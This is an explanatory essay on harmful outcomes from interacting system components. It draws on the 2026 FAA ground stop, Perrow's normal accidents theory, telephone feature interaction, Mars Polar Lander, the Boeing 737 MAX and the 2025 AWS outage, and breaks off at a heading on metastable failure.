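# Unintended outcomes from interacting software components, and what AI adds to the difficulty of explaining them

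## What it means for a system to do what nobody decided

Different people design, buy, configure and run the parts of a large digital system. Sometimes the system does something harmful that none of them chose, because separate decisions that were each ordinary at the time combine badly. Researchers have called such outcomes system accidents, component interaction accidents and emergent misbehaviour. Much of the theory comes from nuclear power, aviation and computer networks, and is older than today's AI. It is relevant to AI because models that learn from data, and programs that act with little supervision, now operate inside the same kinds of system.

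### The ground stop of 13 November 2026

At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 13 November 2026, radar and radio links became unstable at 17 of the 22 en route centres, where controllers direct high-altitude traffic over the United States. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, ordered a nationwide ground stop, keeping departing aircraft on the ground. Traffic resumed at 8:15 p.m., according to the FAA timeline in Hanson's *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (2026). The stop was the longest of its kind since the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Straits Times reported in *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026) that 1.5 million passengers were disrupted.

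The links run over a telecommunications network that the contractor L3Harris has operated for the FAA since 2002. Parts of it still rely on time-division multiplexing, an old telephone technique that gives each connection a fixed, recurring slot on a shared line. L3Harris has been moving the network from copper wire to optical fibre, and that afternoon it was installing a new device at a radio facility in El Dorado, Arkansas. Soon after a technician turned the device on, roughly 1,000 connection attempts hit the network every four to five seconds and destabilised the older equipment. In its early findings, the FAA also pointed to radar equipment in Amarillo, Texas. The network stabilised once L3Harris blocked both sites.

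The parties agree on roughly that much. In a statement of 30 November, L3Harris (2026) attributed the flood to an incompatibility between two types of router and said that a recent upgrade of one circuit from copper to fibre had "compounded" the incompatibility. The company said it had asked the router manufacturer, which it did not name, to modify its software.

Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which owns Juniper Networks, the maker of the new device, denies that its product was at fault. In Burke's *L3Harris Technologies* (2026), HPE says that the device did exactly what its configuration required, and that HPE is not the manufacturer from which L3Harris wants new software. HPE describes the product as a bridge that converts signals from the old circuits into the data packets that modern networks carry, not as a router. In an earlier interview, Burke's *CEO Antonio Neri Says HPE Circuit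 To Packet Device Worked ‘As Configured’* (2026), HPE's chief executive said that the device had multicasting, a function for sending one message to many receivers at once, switched on although this use did not need it. If HPE is right about the software request, the request most likely went to Cisco, which made the older routers, but Cisco has not commented.

The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, gave a third account to a House committee on 1 December. According to MPR News, in *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026), he said technicians first tried to install the device on 21 October and failed. When they came back on 13 November, a flaw in the fibre line kept the device from configuring itself properly, and the technician "ultimately forced it through". This caused a cascade of signalling over a backup copper line that spread to the control centres.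 Bedford called this a bad installation and a bad configuration. But Burke reported that Bedford also told the committee about a design flaw that nobody had noticed until "three different elements combined exactly at the same time".

A day later, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told a Senate subcommittee that L3Harris had misconfigured the device and monitored the network inadequately. ABC News, in *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026), also reported his admission that the FAA had not supervised the contractor closely enough.

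The cause was still in dispute in early December. Bedford testified to a faulty fibre line and a forced installation, but L3Harris mentioned neither in its statement. ABC News, in *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026), described the bad installation as only the "preliminary root cause". The accounts had also changed before then. On the day of the ground stop, unnamed sources told CBS News, for *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop*, that a network update had led to a reboot and a crash. Three days later, in an interview that Burke (2026) quoted in *FAA Air Traffic Ground Stop Investigation*, Duffy stressed that the new routers had kept working while obsolete Cisco equipment failed. These accounts differ more about blame than about the facts. A router mismatch, a needless setting, a bad fibre line, a hasty technician and equipment from 2001 could all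 have been necessary for the failure.

Microsoft also had an outage in the same week, and some people blamed AI for that month's failures, but none of L3Harris, HPE or the FAA has named AI as a cause of the ground stop.

### Component failure and interaction failure

A component is a part of a system with its own task and its own interface to the rest. Examples include the bridge at El Dorado, the fibre line, the old routers, the technician and the team that was supposed to be watching the network.

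Some components, called learned components, get their behaviour from machine learning, which means fitting a program to examples instead of writing out its rules. One example is a model fitted to past flight records to forecast delays. A model input is a measured property that the model uses to make its prediction, such as the wind speed at the destination. Engineers often call this a feature. An AI agent is a program in which a language model, a learned component that produces text, chooses and carries out a series of actions with tools such as a search engine or a command line.

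In a component failure, a part stops doing what its specification requires. An interaction failure is a harmful outcome that comes from how components combine, even where each did what its specification required. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents in systems that depend on software, drew this distinction in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) because she thought safety engineering had concentrated on component failures. Its standard remedy was to make each part more reliable. Reliability is the probability that a part will do what its specification says for a given time under given conditions, while safety is the absence of losses and belongs to the whole system. A perfectly reliable part can still contribute to an accident if its specification is wrong for the circumstances that arise. Software is the clearest example because it does not wear out. According to Leveson, in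 most accidents that involve software, the program met its requirements, but the requirements were wrong or incomplete.

HPE's defence that its device worked as configured fits this pattern. It means that the device's behaviour matched its settings, but does not establish whether those settings suited a network full of decades-old equipment, or who should have known that they did not. Bedford's version does include a component failure, the flaw in the fibre line. But a flaw in one line at a remote radio site cannot on its own explain why radar became unreliable at centres across the country. Explaining that requires the line, the device, the copper backup and the old equipment together, so the ground stop was largely an interaction failure on either version.

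Interaction failures are hard to catch in testing because a long run of clean installations is weak evidence about a combination of conditions that never arose in any of them. In the FAA case, the government has said that installing 68 similar devices caused no trouble. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flood needs three independent conditions and that each holds at one installation in twenty. All three then coincide at one installation in 8,000 (20 × 20 × 20), so the chance that 68 installations in a row go well is above 99 per cent, even if all 68 have the same latent defect, a fault that does nothing until particular conditions arise. An engineer who tested each condition separately would see nothing wrong either. The real conditions may well have been more common, or correlated, given that a second site also misbehaved.

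### Emergent behaviour

People often call such outcomes emergent, meaning that one cannot readily predict them from the components taken one at a time. Jeffrey Mogul, a computer scientist then at HP Labs, brought the idea to systems engineering in *Emergent (Mis)behavior vs. Complex Software Systems* (2006). Because emergent behaviour can be useful, he used "emergent misbehavior" for the kind that engineers want to avoid. He classified it into forms such as thrashing (a system spends its effort switching between tasks instead of doing them), unwanted synchronisation and deadlock. He also listed typical causes, including unexpected sharing of resources, large scale, decentralised control, unexpected loads and misconfiguration. Several of these causes appear in the competing accounts of the ground stop.

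The word "emergence" can suggest something mysterious, and in the strong sense that philosophers give it, the whole has powers that its parts cannot account for. In *Weak Emergence* (1997), the philosopher Mark Bedau proposed a more modest notion, on which a property of the whole is weakly emergent if it follows from the parts and their circumstances but can be derived only by simulating the system step by step. Such a property can be fully explained, even though there is no faster way to predict it.

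Mogul's subject is close to Bedau's notion but looser, because "readily" depends on who is predicting and with what tools. An interaction failure therefore need not be emergent. If a company knows from its own tests that two devices clash and connects them anyway, the harm comes from the combination, but anyone with the test results could have foreseen it. This difference matters in the dispute over the ground stop. Bedford's remark about a flaw that nobody noticed describes an emergent outcome. But somebody may have noticed the flaw, since Duffy's memo to his department's inspector general, the official who investigates misconduct and waste there, lists possible misrepresentations about "pre-deployment testing and disclosure".

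### Are such accidents inevitable?

The best-known theory of these events comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who developed it after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and published it as *Normal Accidents* (1984). He classified systems along two dimensions.

One of Perrow's two dimensions is interactive complexity. In a complex system, parts can affect one another in sequences that the designers did not plan and that operators cannot see or quickly understand, often because one piece of equipment serves several functions. In a linear system such as an assembly line, trouble at one station reaches the next in a visible order. The other dimension is coupling. In a tightly coupled system, there is little time or slack before a disturbance in one component reaches the next. The process cannot wait, the steps have a fixed order, and few substitutes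 exist beyond those the designers provided. Perrow classed a dam as linear and tightly coupled, and a university as complex and loosely coupled. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and he expected what he called system accidents there.

Perrow argued that every component fails sometimes, and that in a complex system small failures can combine in more ways than anyone can list beforehand, so now and then operators face a situation they do not understand. If the system is also tightly coupled, the trouble spreads before they work it out. Extra safety devices help against the failures designers foresaw, but they are also new components with new interactions. Management cannot fully compensate either, because complexity calls for people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling calls for central control and drilled responses, and Perrow thought no organisation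 could supply both. He concluded that some systems will have such accidents however well people run them. "Normal" in his title means built into the system, and he did not think the accidents were frequent.

Perrow's system accidents begin with several component failures that interact unexpectedly, whereas Leveson's interaction accidents may involve no failure at all. Bedford's three elements sound more like Perrow's kind, and HPE's blameless device more like Leveson's. The backup copper line also fits Perrow's point about safety devices, since according to Bedford the cascade took place on that line.

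A group of researchers at Berkeley disagreed with this pessimism. In *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991), Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini described organisations that run hazardous, complex operations for years with very few serious errors. They studied aircraft carriers, an electricity grid and the FAA's air traffic control, and found constant training, overlapping responsibilities, rewards for reporting one's own mistakes, and a flexible chain of command. These organisations followed rank and procedure in routine work, but when the pace increased, authority passed to whoever had the relevant skill. If that is right, Perrow's dilemma about central and local control can be solved in practice.

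Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested the two views against the history of US nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He had expected the record to favour the optimists, but concluded that it fitted Perrow's view better, because there had been a long series of near misses even though none led to an accidental war. Safeguards caused some of these near misses. The Air Force kept a nuclear-armed B-52 circling near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, so that the crew could check whether the radar was still standing if contact was lost. In January 1968 the bomber on that mission crashed a few miles from the base. If a weapon had detonated, commanders might have mistaken the loss of the radar for the start of an attack.

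Karen Marais, Nicolas Dulac and Leveson criticized both camps in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2004). They pointed out that air traffic control is a poor counterexample to Perrow because its designers deliberately made it loosely coupled. The designers divided the airspace into sectors with tightly controlled handovers and kept aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake in time. The system's good record therefore shows little about systems that are complex and tightly coupled. They also objected that Perrow's argument that accidents in such systems are inevitable relies on the shortcomings of redundancy, when engineers can also remove a hazard or loosen the coupling. Finally, they said both camps confused reliability with safety.

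The ground stop supports much of this. Sectors limit how far a controller's error can spread, but the centres shared a telecommunications network, through which one installation in Arkansas disrupted 17 of them. The network was therefore much more tightly coupled than the airspace. The system was also safe without being reliable. The service failed badly, but the FAA kept traffic safe by halting departures for hours, an order it attributed to "an abundance of caution" in its *Nationwide Ground Stop*.

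The theory is also hard to test. Perrow gave no scale for complexity or coupling, so critics can dispute where any system belongs. Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who studies industrial disasters, challenged the founding example in *Was Three Mile Island a "Normal Accident"?* (2001). He argued that ordinary management failings explain the accident, since the industry had not acted on warnings from earlier incidents. Calling an accident inevitable also leaves open when it will happen. If a system has a constant and independent probability p of a serious accident each year, the chance of at least one in n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which approaches certainty as n grows for any p above zero. If p is one in a hundred, the chance over a century is 63 per cent; if p is one in a thousand, it is about 10 per cent. An accident is "inevitable" in both systems, but anyone would prefer the second. The theory's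 defenders can answer any good safety record by saying that the accident has not happened yet. The optimists' view is hard to test for a similar reason, since they can answer any accident by saying that the organisation was not a highly reliable one after all.

Both views could cite the FAA's upgrade as evidence. Bedford told the House committee that the agency had finished 3,700 conversions from copper to fibre, which looks like competence. One installation then stopped departures across the country, as Perrow would expect. His theory seems to survive as a weaker claim, that designers of such systems cannot list every harmful interaction in advance, and that slack between components determines how far the ones they missed will spread. How often such failures happen depends on design and management, and calling them "inevitable" does not help estimate their frequency.

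### Four meanings of "explain the outcome"

People who demand an explanation of an event like this may be asking any of four questions, and evidence that answers one can be useless for another.

An account of what happened gives a sequence of events with times and places, based on logs and measurements. For the ground stop, even this account is incomplete. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancelled flights and cautioned that the stop did not directly cause all of them, while BNN Bloomberg, in *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue* (2026), reported more than 18,000. According to the same story, Duffy told senators that he could not get the logs because L3Harris owns them, and L3Harris replied that the FAA had had full access and had been reviewing them at the company's headquarters since 14 November.

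A complete log would show that the flood followed the installation, but not whether it would have happened with a sound fibre line, with multicasting off, or with newer routers at the other end. To find the cause, somebody has to vary the conditions and watch, which is presumably why investigators took a piece of the Cisco equipment to an L3Harris laboratory in Florida.

Whether it will happen again depends only partly on the answers to the first two questions. L3Harris stopped the flood by cutting off two sites, before anyone had established its origin. The FAA then switched off the suspect function on more than 60 other Juniper devices and halted new installations. Such measures can prevent this flood from recurring even if nobody fully understands it. Preventing the next failure of the same general kind takes more. In 2009 an FAA outage delayed 820 flights. Hanson recalls that the inspector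 general traced it to a router misconfigured by a technician from Harris, a forerunner of L3Harris. Knowing the cause of that outage did not prevent another disruption seventeen years later, which may also have come from a faulty configuration.

Responsibility for such an outcome depends on duties, contracts and authority as well as on what caused it. Bedford said that he took full responsibility, though he had not installed anything himself. Duffy blamed the contractor and conceded weak oversight, and Senator Tammy Duckworth told him that the department should supervise its contractors at every step. The inspector general has been asked to examine whether L3Harris broke its contract or submitted false claims. The FAA still has 1,500 copper lines to convert, and a finding against the company would not show whether converting one of them could start another flood.

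## Design decisions that work alone and fail in combination

### The feature interaction problem

Telephone companies offer call waiting and call forwarding as separate features. Call waiting tells a subscriber who is already on the phone that someone else is calling. Call forwarding, in its usual form for busy lines, sends the second caller to another number. If a subscriber has both and a second call comes in during the first, each feature's response is correct on its own, but the exchange cannot carry out both. The conflict never arises when the line is free, so a subscriber could have both features for months before noticing it.

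Engineers call this the feature interaction problem, and telephone researchers have held workshops on it since 1992. It occurs when two features each meet their own requirement when run alone, but the system fails at least one of those requirements when both are switched on.

The requirements of call waiting and call forwarding contradict each other. Debugging can't resolve this, because somebody has to decide which feature takes priority. In other cases the requirements are compatible, but one feature breaks an assumption that another depends on. Suppose a parent blocks calls from the home phone to a certain number, and a child rings a friend whose phone forwards calls to that number. The call goes through, because the blocking feature checks only the number dialled. Its designers assumed that a call ends where the caller sends it, which was true until another team introduced forwarding.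 *A Feature Interaction Benchmark for IN and Beyond* (Cameron, Griffeth and colleagues, 1994) collects telephone examples of both kinds and lists broken assumptions among the main causes.

### How much testing can cover

A product with 100 features has 4,950 pairs of features (100 × 99 ÷ 2) and 161,700 triples. If each feature can only be on or off, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible configurations, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Testing them all at a billion per second would take roughly 40 trillion years.

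Testing only pairs is much easier than these numbers suggest, because one test covers many pairs at once. Three on/off features have eight configurations, but four of them cover every setting of every pair: all three on, and each one on by itself. At least four are needed because features 1 and 2 have four joint settings, and a configuration can contain only one of them. *How Low Can We Go?* (2025) applies this reasoning to large configurable systems. Its method searches for large sets of pair settings in which no two can occur in the same configuration. Each setting in such a set needs its own test, so the size of the set is a minimum for the number of tests. For 100 independent on/off features, ten well-chosen tests are enough to cover all pairs.

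The four configurations in the small example leave out the one with features 1 and 2 on and feature 3 off, so the test would miss a fault that needs exactly those three conditions. Whether testing pairs is enough therefore depends on how many conditions real faults need.

Richard Kuhn, a computer scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has studied software failures caused by combinations of conditions since the late 1990s. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) combined earlier results on medical devices, a web browser and a web server with new data from a NASA database project. One of the medical devices failed only when two conditions were met: the altitude adjustment was zero metres and the flow was below 2.2 litres per minute (Kuhn, 2012, *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*). The table gives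 the percentage of faults that needed no more than a given number of conditions.

| Conditions needed, at most | Medical devices | Browser | Server | NASA database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 29 | 42 | 68 |
| 2 | 97 | 76 | 70 | 93 |
| 3 | 99 | 95 | 89 | 98 |
| 4 | 100 | 97 | 96 | 100 |
| 5 | 100 | 99 | 96 | 100 |
| 6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Testing all pairs would thus have exposed 97 per cent of the faults in the medical devices but only 70 per cent of those in the server. According to NIST's *Our Research Program*, later studies brought the total to thousands of failure reports, all or nearly all involving six variables or fewer. If that holds generally, testing every combination of values for any six variables would expose almost as many faults as exhaustive testing.

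The data come from faults that somebody noticed and traced to particular conditions. A fault that needs eight conditions is less likely to be among them, and this bias is hard to remove. In the medical study, only 109 of 342 recall reports had enough detail to count the conditions. Kuhn and colleagues also limited their conclusion to variables with a few discrete values, and to software whose behaviour does not depend on complex sequences of events. Control software for vehicles and spacecraft often falls outside both limits.

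Someone also has to think of a condition before it can enter a test plan. Testers would probably not have thought to include the flaw in the fibre line at El Dorado. And each test needs an expected result to compare with the actual one. There may have been no expected result for call waiting combined with call forwarding, so a tester could run that combination, see the exchange forward the call and mark the test as passed.

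### Cars and drones

Features in a car can send conflicting commands to the same brakes and steering, which makes conflicts more dangerous than in telephony. In *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search* (2018), Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues looked for such conflicts in two versions of an industrial self-driving system. They ran the system in a simulator and used a search algorithm to change the traffic situation step by step, bringing it closer to one where one feature's command would override another's and break a safety requirement. Their method found more than twice as many interaction failures as two standard ways of guiding the search. Engineers who knew the system confirmed that the failures were real faults their own analysis of the features had missed.

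Once a conflict is found, the vehicle still has to resolve it, usually with a priority list that keeps one feature on and switches the others off. Chu, Shedden and colleagues objected, in *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening* (2023), that the losing feature may also matter for safety. For example, one feature might keep a drone inside a boundary while another keeps it away from a pursuing aircraft. Their method has both features temporarily accept a slightly worse result, such as a smaller distance from the boundary and from the aircraft, so that neither requirement is abandoned. This only works for requirements that can be partly met, which rules out features like call forwarding, where a telephone exchange either forwards a call or doesn't.

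Another approach is to rule out bad combinations before flight. *A Family-Based Approach to Safety Cases for Controlled Airspaces* (2025) describes a model of 51 features for small drones that want to enter controlled airspace, covering the pilot, the vehicle, the airspace and the weather. The model includes constraints between features, and once engineers translate it into logic, a program can check whether a combination is valid and count the valid ones. This helps an authority that has to approve many similar drones. But such a model can only reject combinations that break a constraint someone has written down, so it helps less with interactions nobody has foreseen.

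### Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999 and was never heard from again. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission, appointed a review board. The board's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) concluded that the lander had most probably switched off its engines 40 metres above the ground.

Each of the three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the surface. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. But the legs unfolded during the descent, and the jolt usually made the sensors signal contact for a moment. JPL reconstructed what the software would then have done:

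1. Minutes before the landing, the software started to read each sensor every 10 milliseconds.
2. At about 1,500 metres, with the lander hanging from its parachute, the legs unfolded. If a sensor showed contact at two readings in a row, the software recorded a touchdown for that leg. A false signal of 20 milliseconds or more always had this effect, and one under 10 milliseconds never did. In between, it depended on when the readings fell.
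3. The false signal died away, but the software kept the record.
4. At 40 metres, the software checked for sensors that were stuck on, so that it could ignore them. By now the sensors were reading correctly, and they passed.
5. The software then enabled engine shutdown, found a recorded touchdown from a healthy sensor, and stopped the engines. The lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second, instead of the planned 2.4.

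One more line of code to clear the old record would have prevented this. Engineers later added it to the next lander's software.

Several groups unintentionally contributed to the error. The systems engineers wanted the readings to start early because sudden changes in processor load had caused trouble on other missions. They knew that early readings might be wrong, so they also required the software not to use the data until the lander was close to the ground. The project dropped this second requirement when it turned the system requirements into a specification for the programmers. The programmers wrote code that matched the specification, and nobody tested for the missing requirement.

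The mechanical engineers had the missing information, because a test of the legs on 16 June 1997 had shown the false signals. Two weeks later the software team reviewed the touchdown code without the engineer responsible for the sensors. The last good chance to catch the problem came in June 1998, when technicians unfolded the legs on the actual spacecraft with the flight software running, but an error in a wiring drawing kept the sensor signals from getting through. The technicians corrected the wiring and pushed up on the footpads to confirm that the sensors worked, but did not unfold the legs again.

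Some of the tests gave the team false confidence. They had simulated a sensor that was permanently on, and the software correctly ignored it. The dangerous case was a sensor that came on briefly and then recovered before the check. That is a sequence of events, which the conclusion of Kuhn and colleagues doesn't cover. A test engineer working on the next lander found the fault by accident. He pressed the touchdown-simulation button too early, let go when he noticed his mistake, and was surprised when the software later cut the thrust.

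The explanation is still only probable, because the project had saved money by leaving out the lander's ability to send data during its descent. The board considered 33 ways in which the lander could have been lost and judged seven plausible, including a bad landing site and loss of control. A separate review, NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Summary Report* (2000), concluded more cautiously that premature shutdown was almost certain if the lander reached its final powered descent. This seems well supported, because most of the leg tests produced signals long enough to trigger the fault.

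### Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, Lion Air flight 610 on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019. In total, 346 people on board died. Both aircraft had a program called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots.

MCAS was itself the result of an interaction. To compete with Airbus, Boeing decided in 2011 to put larger engines on its existing 737. The engines did not fit under the low wings, so Boeing mounted them higher and further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added MCAS to compensate. It read the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail if that angle became too large.

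Four further decisions mattered for the crashes. Much of what follows comes from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), an investigation by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

**One sensor.** The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but Boeing's design used only one at a time. Boeing engineers questioned this in 2015, as did an employee the FAA had authorised to act for it. Colleagues did not investigate the concern thoroughly, and no rule required anyone to tell the FAA about it. The single sensor was less of a weakness in the original design because, as Gates and Baker reported in *The inside story of MCAS* (2019), the program also had to detect a high g-force before it acted. A false reading from one instrument could not trigger it.

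Flight tests showed that the aircraft also needed help at low speed, where a stall can develop without a high g-force. Boeing therefore dropped the g-force condition and let MCAS move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees each time it acted, instead of 0.6. The programme's senior leaders approved the redesign on 30 March 2016. When Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved MCAS, he did not know that it relied on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly.

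Boeing followed FAA guidance in assuming that pilots would react to a malfunction within three seconds. It rated an unintended MCAS activation as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". That rating helped justify using a single sensor, because the FAA's rule against depending on any one part applies to failures that would be catastrophic. But in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA, the airlines or their pilots about this test. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes the Indonesian investigators, who found that the assumption about pilots was wrong, particularly once MCAS activated repeatedly.

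Hours after the redesign was approved in March, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual, and the FAA agreed. The House staff cite an email from Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, who made the request. Federal prosecutors later alleged that Forkner learned of the redesign only that November and then hid it from the FAA, but a jury acquitted him in 2022. If he did not know about the redesign in March, he had the earlier, weaker version of MCAS in mind when he made the request.

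On both flights, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was far too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, stopped when the pilots used their trim switches, and then pushed it down again. The Lion Air pilots' manual did not describe MCAS, but the Ethiopian crew had access to a warning that Boeing and the FAA issued after the first crash.

The crashes involved a broken sensor, but they still count as interaction failures because a bad reading from one sensor should not have been able to crash an airliner. The official Indonesian report lists nine contributing factors. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* quotes the report's definition of a contributing factor as one whose removal would have made the accident less likely or less severe. This definition did not require the investigators to find one decisive mistake. A second sensor, a smaller stabiliser movement or a better informed crew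 might each have prevented the accident.

These four decisions were not really independent, though. In 2013 Boeing had deliberately avoided describing MCAS as a new function, because that would have meant more certification work and pilot training. Boeing left MCAS out of the manual for the same reason. A shortage of money also affected the Mars project, which the independent NASA team judged to be underfunded by at least 30 per cent. When the same pressure affects many decisions, bad combinations are more common than they would be if the decisions were independent.

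The House report came from a political process, and both Boeing and the FAA have maintained that the certification complied with the rules. Their position is compatible with the report, because the committee's staff accepted that the aircraft was compliant and took this as evidence that the rules were inadequate.

### Looking for unsafe commands instead of broken parts

The two kinds of hazard analysis that engineers use most often both start from failure. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists the ways each component can fail and works up to the consequences. Fault tree analysis starts with an accident and works down to the events that could combine to cause it. A leg sensor that signals briefly when jolted has not really failed, so an analyst can easily leave it off an FMEA's list.

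Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to deal with such cases. It treats accidents as control problems. Analysts first define the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then draw the system as a set of controllers, which may be programs, people or organisations, with the commands each one gives and the feedback it receives. For each command, they look for circumstances that would make it unsafe. The *STPA Handbook* (2018), by Leveson and John Thomas, lists four ways this can happen: the controller does not give a command that is needed, gives one that causes a hazard, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applies it for too long or not long enough. Finally, the analysts ask what could lead the controller to do this.

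The Mars lander's command to stop the engines makes a small example:

- If the software does not give the command after touchdown, the lander may tip over.
- If it gives the command in the air, the lander falls.
- If it gives the command more than 50 milliseconds after touchdown, the lander may again tip over.
- The question of duration does not arise, because this is a single command and not a continuous one like pressure on a brake.

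The analyst then takes the second case and asks why the software might stop the engines in the air. It does so when its stored record shows a touchdown. That record can be wrong because a sensor has broken, which FMEA would also find, or because the reading is old or something other than the ground moved the sensor. The analyst would therefore derive a requirement that readings from before the final descent must not count towards engine shutdown. The project had this requirement, but it did not reach the programmers.

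Almost any method looks good once the answer is known. JPL had used a fault tree shortly before the landing, after losing another Mars spacecraft that September. More than 50 senior experts worked on it, and they listed a premature touchdown signal as a possible cause of failure. The contractor, Lockheed Martin, described how it had designed and tested the software, and the experts accepted this description. So the experts had found the right hazard with the older method, but they then relied on a mistaken account of the code, and STPA would not have protected them from that.

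Comparisons of the methods give mixed results. Leveson and Thomas report that in every evaluation they know of, STPA found all the causes the older methods found and many more, often involving software or parts that had not failed. In some, the system had already had an accident that the analysts did not know about, and only STPA found its cause. These results are impressive, but they come from the method's developers.

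Abdulkhaleq and Wagner ran a more controlled test in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques for Safety-Critical Software* (2015). They had 21 students apply STPA, FMEA and fault trees to a train door, an anti-lock brake and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The students found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use. STPA produced more software safety requirements but took longer. In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA Safety Analysis Methods* (2019), Sulaman, Beer and colleagues applied FMEA and STPA to a single collision-avoidance system for cars and got similar results from both.

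The two studies may disagree because the results depend heavily on the analysts. An experienced engineer can put a design error into an FMEA even though the form is meant for failures, while a student will probably follow the form. A longer list of hazards is also not necessarily better, since some entries may be trivial and nobody has a complete list to compare it with. None of these comparisons measured accidents. Measuring them would mean following many similar projects for years, some using STPA and others not, and serious accidents are so rare that even a large study might not find a difference.

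## How timing, load and automatic recovery turn small faults into outages

The Mars lander's software probably cut the engines because of an outdated record. In October 2025, an outdated check caused a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power and storage to other companies. AWS repaired the original fault in about two and a half hours, but the disruption in its Northern Virginia region lasted more than fourteen hours, largely because of what its automatic systems did next.

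### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Most of what outsiders know about the outage comes from AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. The outage began with DynamoDB, a database that many customers and many AWS services depend on. Programs find DynamoDB by looking up its name in the Domain Name System (DNS), which returns the numerical addresses of load balancers, machines that spread requests over many servers. A service like DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, and AWS constantly adds load balancers and removes faulty ones, so software has to keep the records current.

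AWS divided this work between two kinds of program. The DNS Planner monitored the load balancers and regularly produced a new plan, which listed the load balancers for each of the service's names, or endpoints, and how much traffic each load balancer should get. The DNS Enactors applied the plans one endpoint at a time. Three Enactors ran independently in separate groups of data centres, so that a failure in one group would not stop the updates.

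Each Enactor worked as follows:

- Before it started on a plan, it checked that the plan was newer than the last one applied. It checked only once, which was normally enough because applying a plan took little time.
- If another Enactor was busy with the same endpoint, it kept trying until it succeeded, so that no endpoint missed an update.
- When it had finished, it deleted plans that were much older than its own, since nobody should have needed them any more.

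Late on 19 October one Enactor, called A in the table, ran into unusually long delays. AWS did not explain them.

| Step | Enactor A | Enactor B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks that its plan is newer than the last one applied, which is true | |
| 2 | Gets held up and keeps retrying several endpoints | Picks up a much newer plan and quickly applies it to every endpoint |
| 3 | Reaches DynamoDB's main endpoint and overwrites the new plan with its old one | Starts to delete old plans |
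| 4 | | Deletes A's plan, which is now the one in use |

At 11:48 p.m. the DNS record for the main endpoint was therefore empty, and programs that used it could no longer open new connections to DynamoDB in the region.

This is a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on the order in which concurrent operations finish. If A had reached the main endpoint before B, B would have replaced the old plan with the new one and nobody would have noticed. AWS made each write a transaction, so an endpoint could never end up with a mixture of two plans, but this did not guarantee that it got the newer one. A second check at the moment of writing would have stopped A from applying the old plan, and a rule against deleting any plan in use would have stopped B from deleting it.

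None of the three Enactors could repair the records, because the deletion had left the system unable to accept another plan from any of them. Engineers identified the problem at 12:38 a.m. and had restored the DNS records by 2:25. Customers could connect again by 2:40, once their computers had discarded the old DNS answers.

The next problem was in EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines. A management program holds a lease on each physical server, a temporary claim that it must renew every few minutes by checking the server's state. AWS does not start new virtual machines on a server without a lease, because the management program may not have current information about that server. The renewals needed DynamoDB, so leases expired throughout the database outage.

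When DynamoDB came back, the management program began to renew the leases. There were so many that attempts timed out before they could finish, and the program queued new attempts. The lease system made no progress, a state AWS calls "congestive collapse", and the engineers had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 they limited incoming work and began restarting selected machines, which emptied the queues. All servers had leases again by 5:28.

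A third system then had to send network settings to all the virtual machines whose launch or shutdown had been delayed, and it fell behind too. New machines started without a working network connection. Another AWS service, the Network Load Balancer, was already using some of them, and they failed its health checks until the settings arrived. The load balancer took machines out of service when they failed a check and put them back when they passed the next one.

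Removing a machine that does not respond is normally right, because customers' requests to it would fail. In this case, some of the removed machines were healthy. The constant switching also overloaded the health-check system, and its slow responses triggered an automatic failover that removed still more capacity, leaving some applications with too little. The connection errors stopped after engineers turned off the automatic failover at 9:36.

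Even a failover that went as planned could cause trouble. During the outage, AWS's support site moved to another region as designed. The site was also designed to skip the system that supplied account information if requests to it failed. Instead, that system returned invalid data, and the site locked out legitimate customers, who could not report problems there for almost three hours.

The whole event lasted 14 hours and 32 minutes, and about four fifths of that came after AWS had restored the DNS records.

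### Metastable failure

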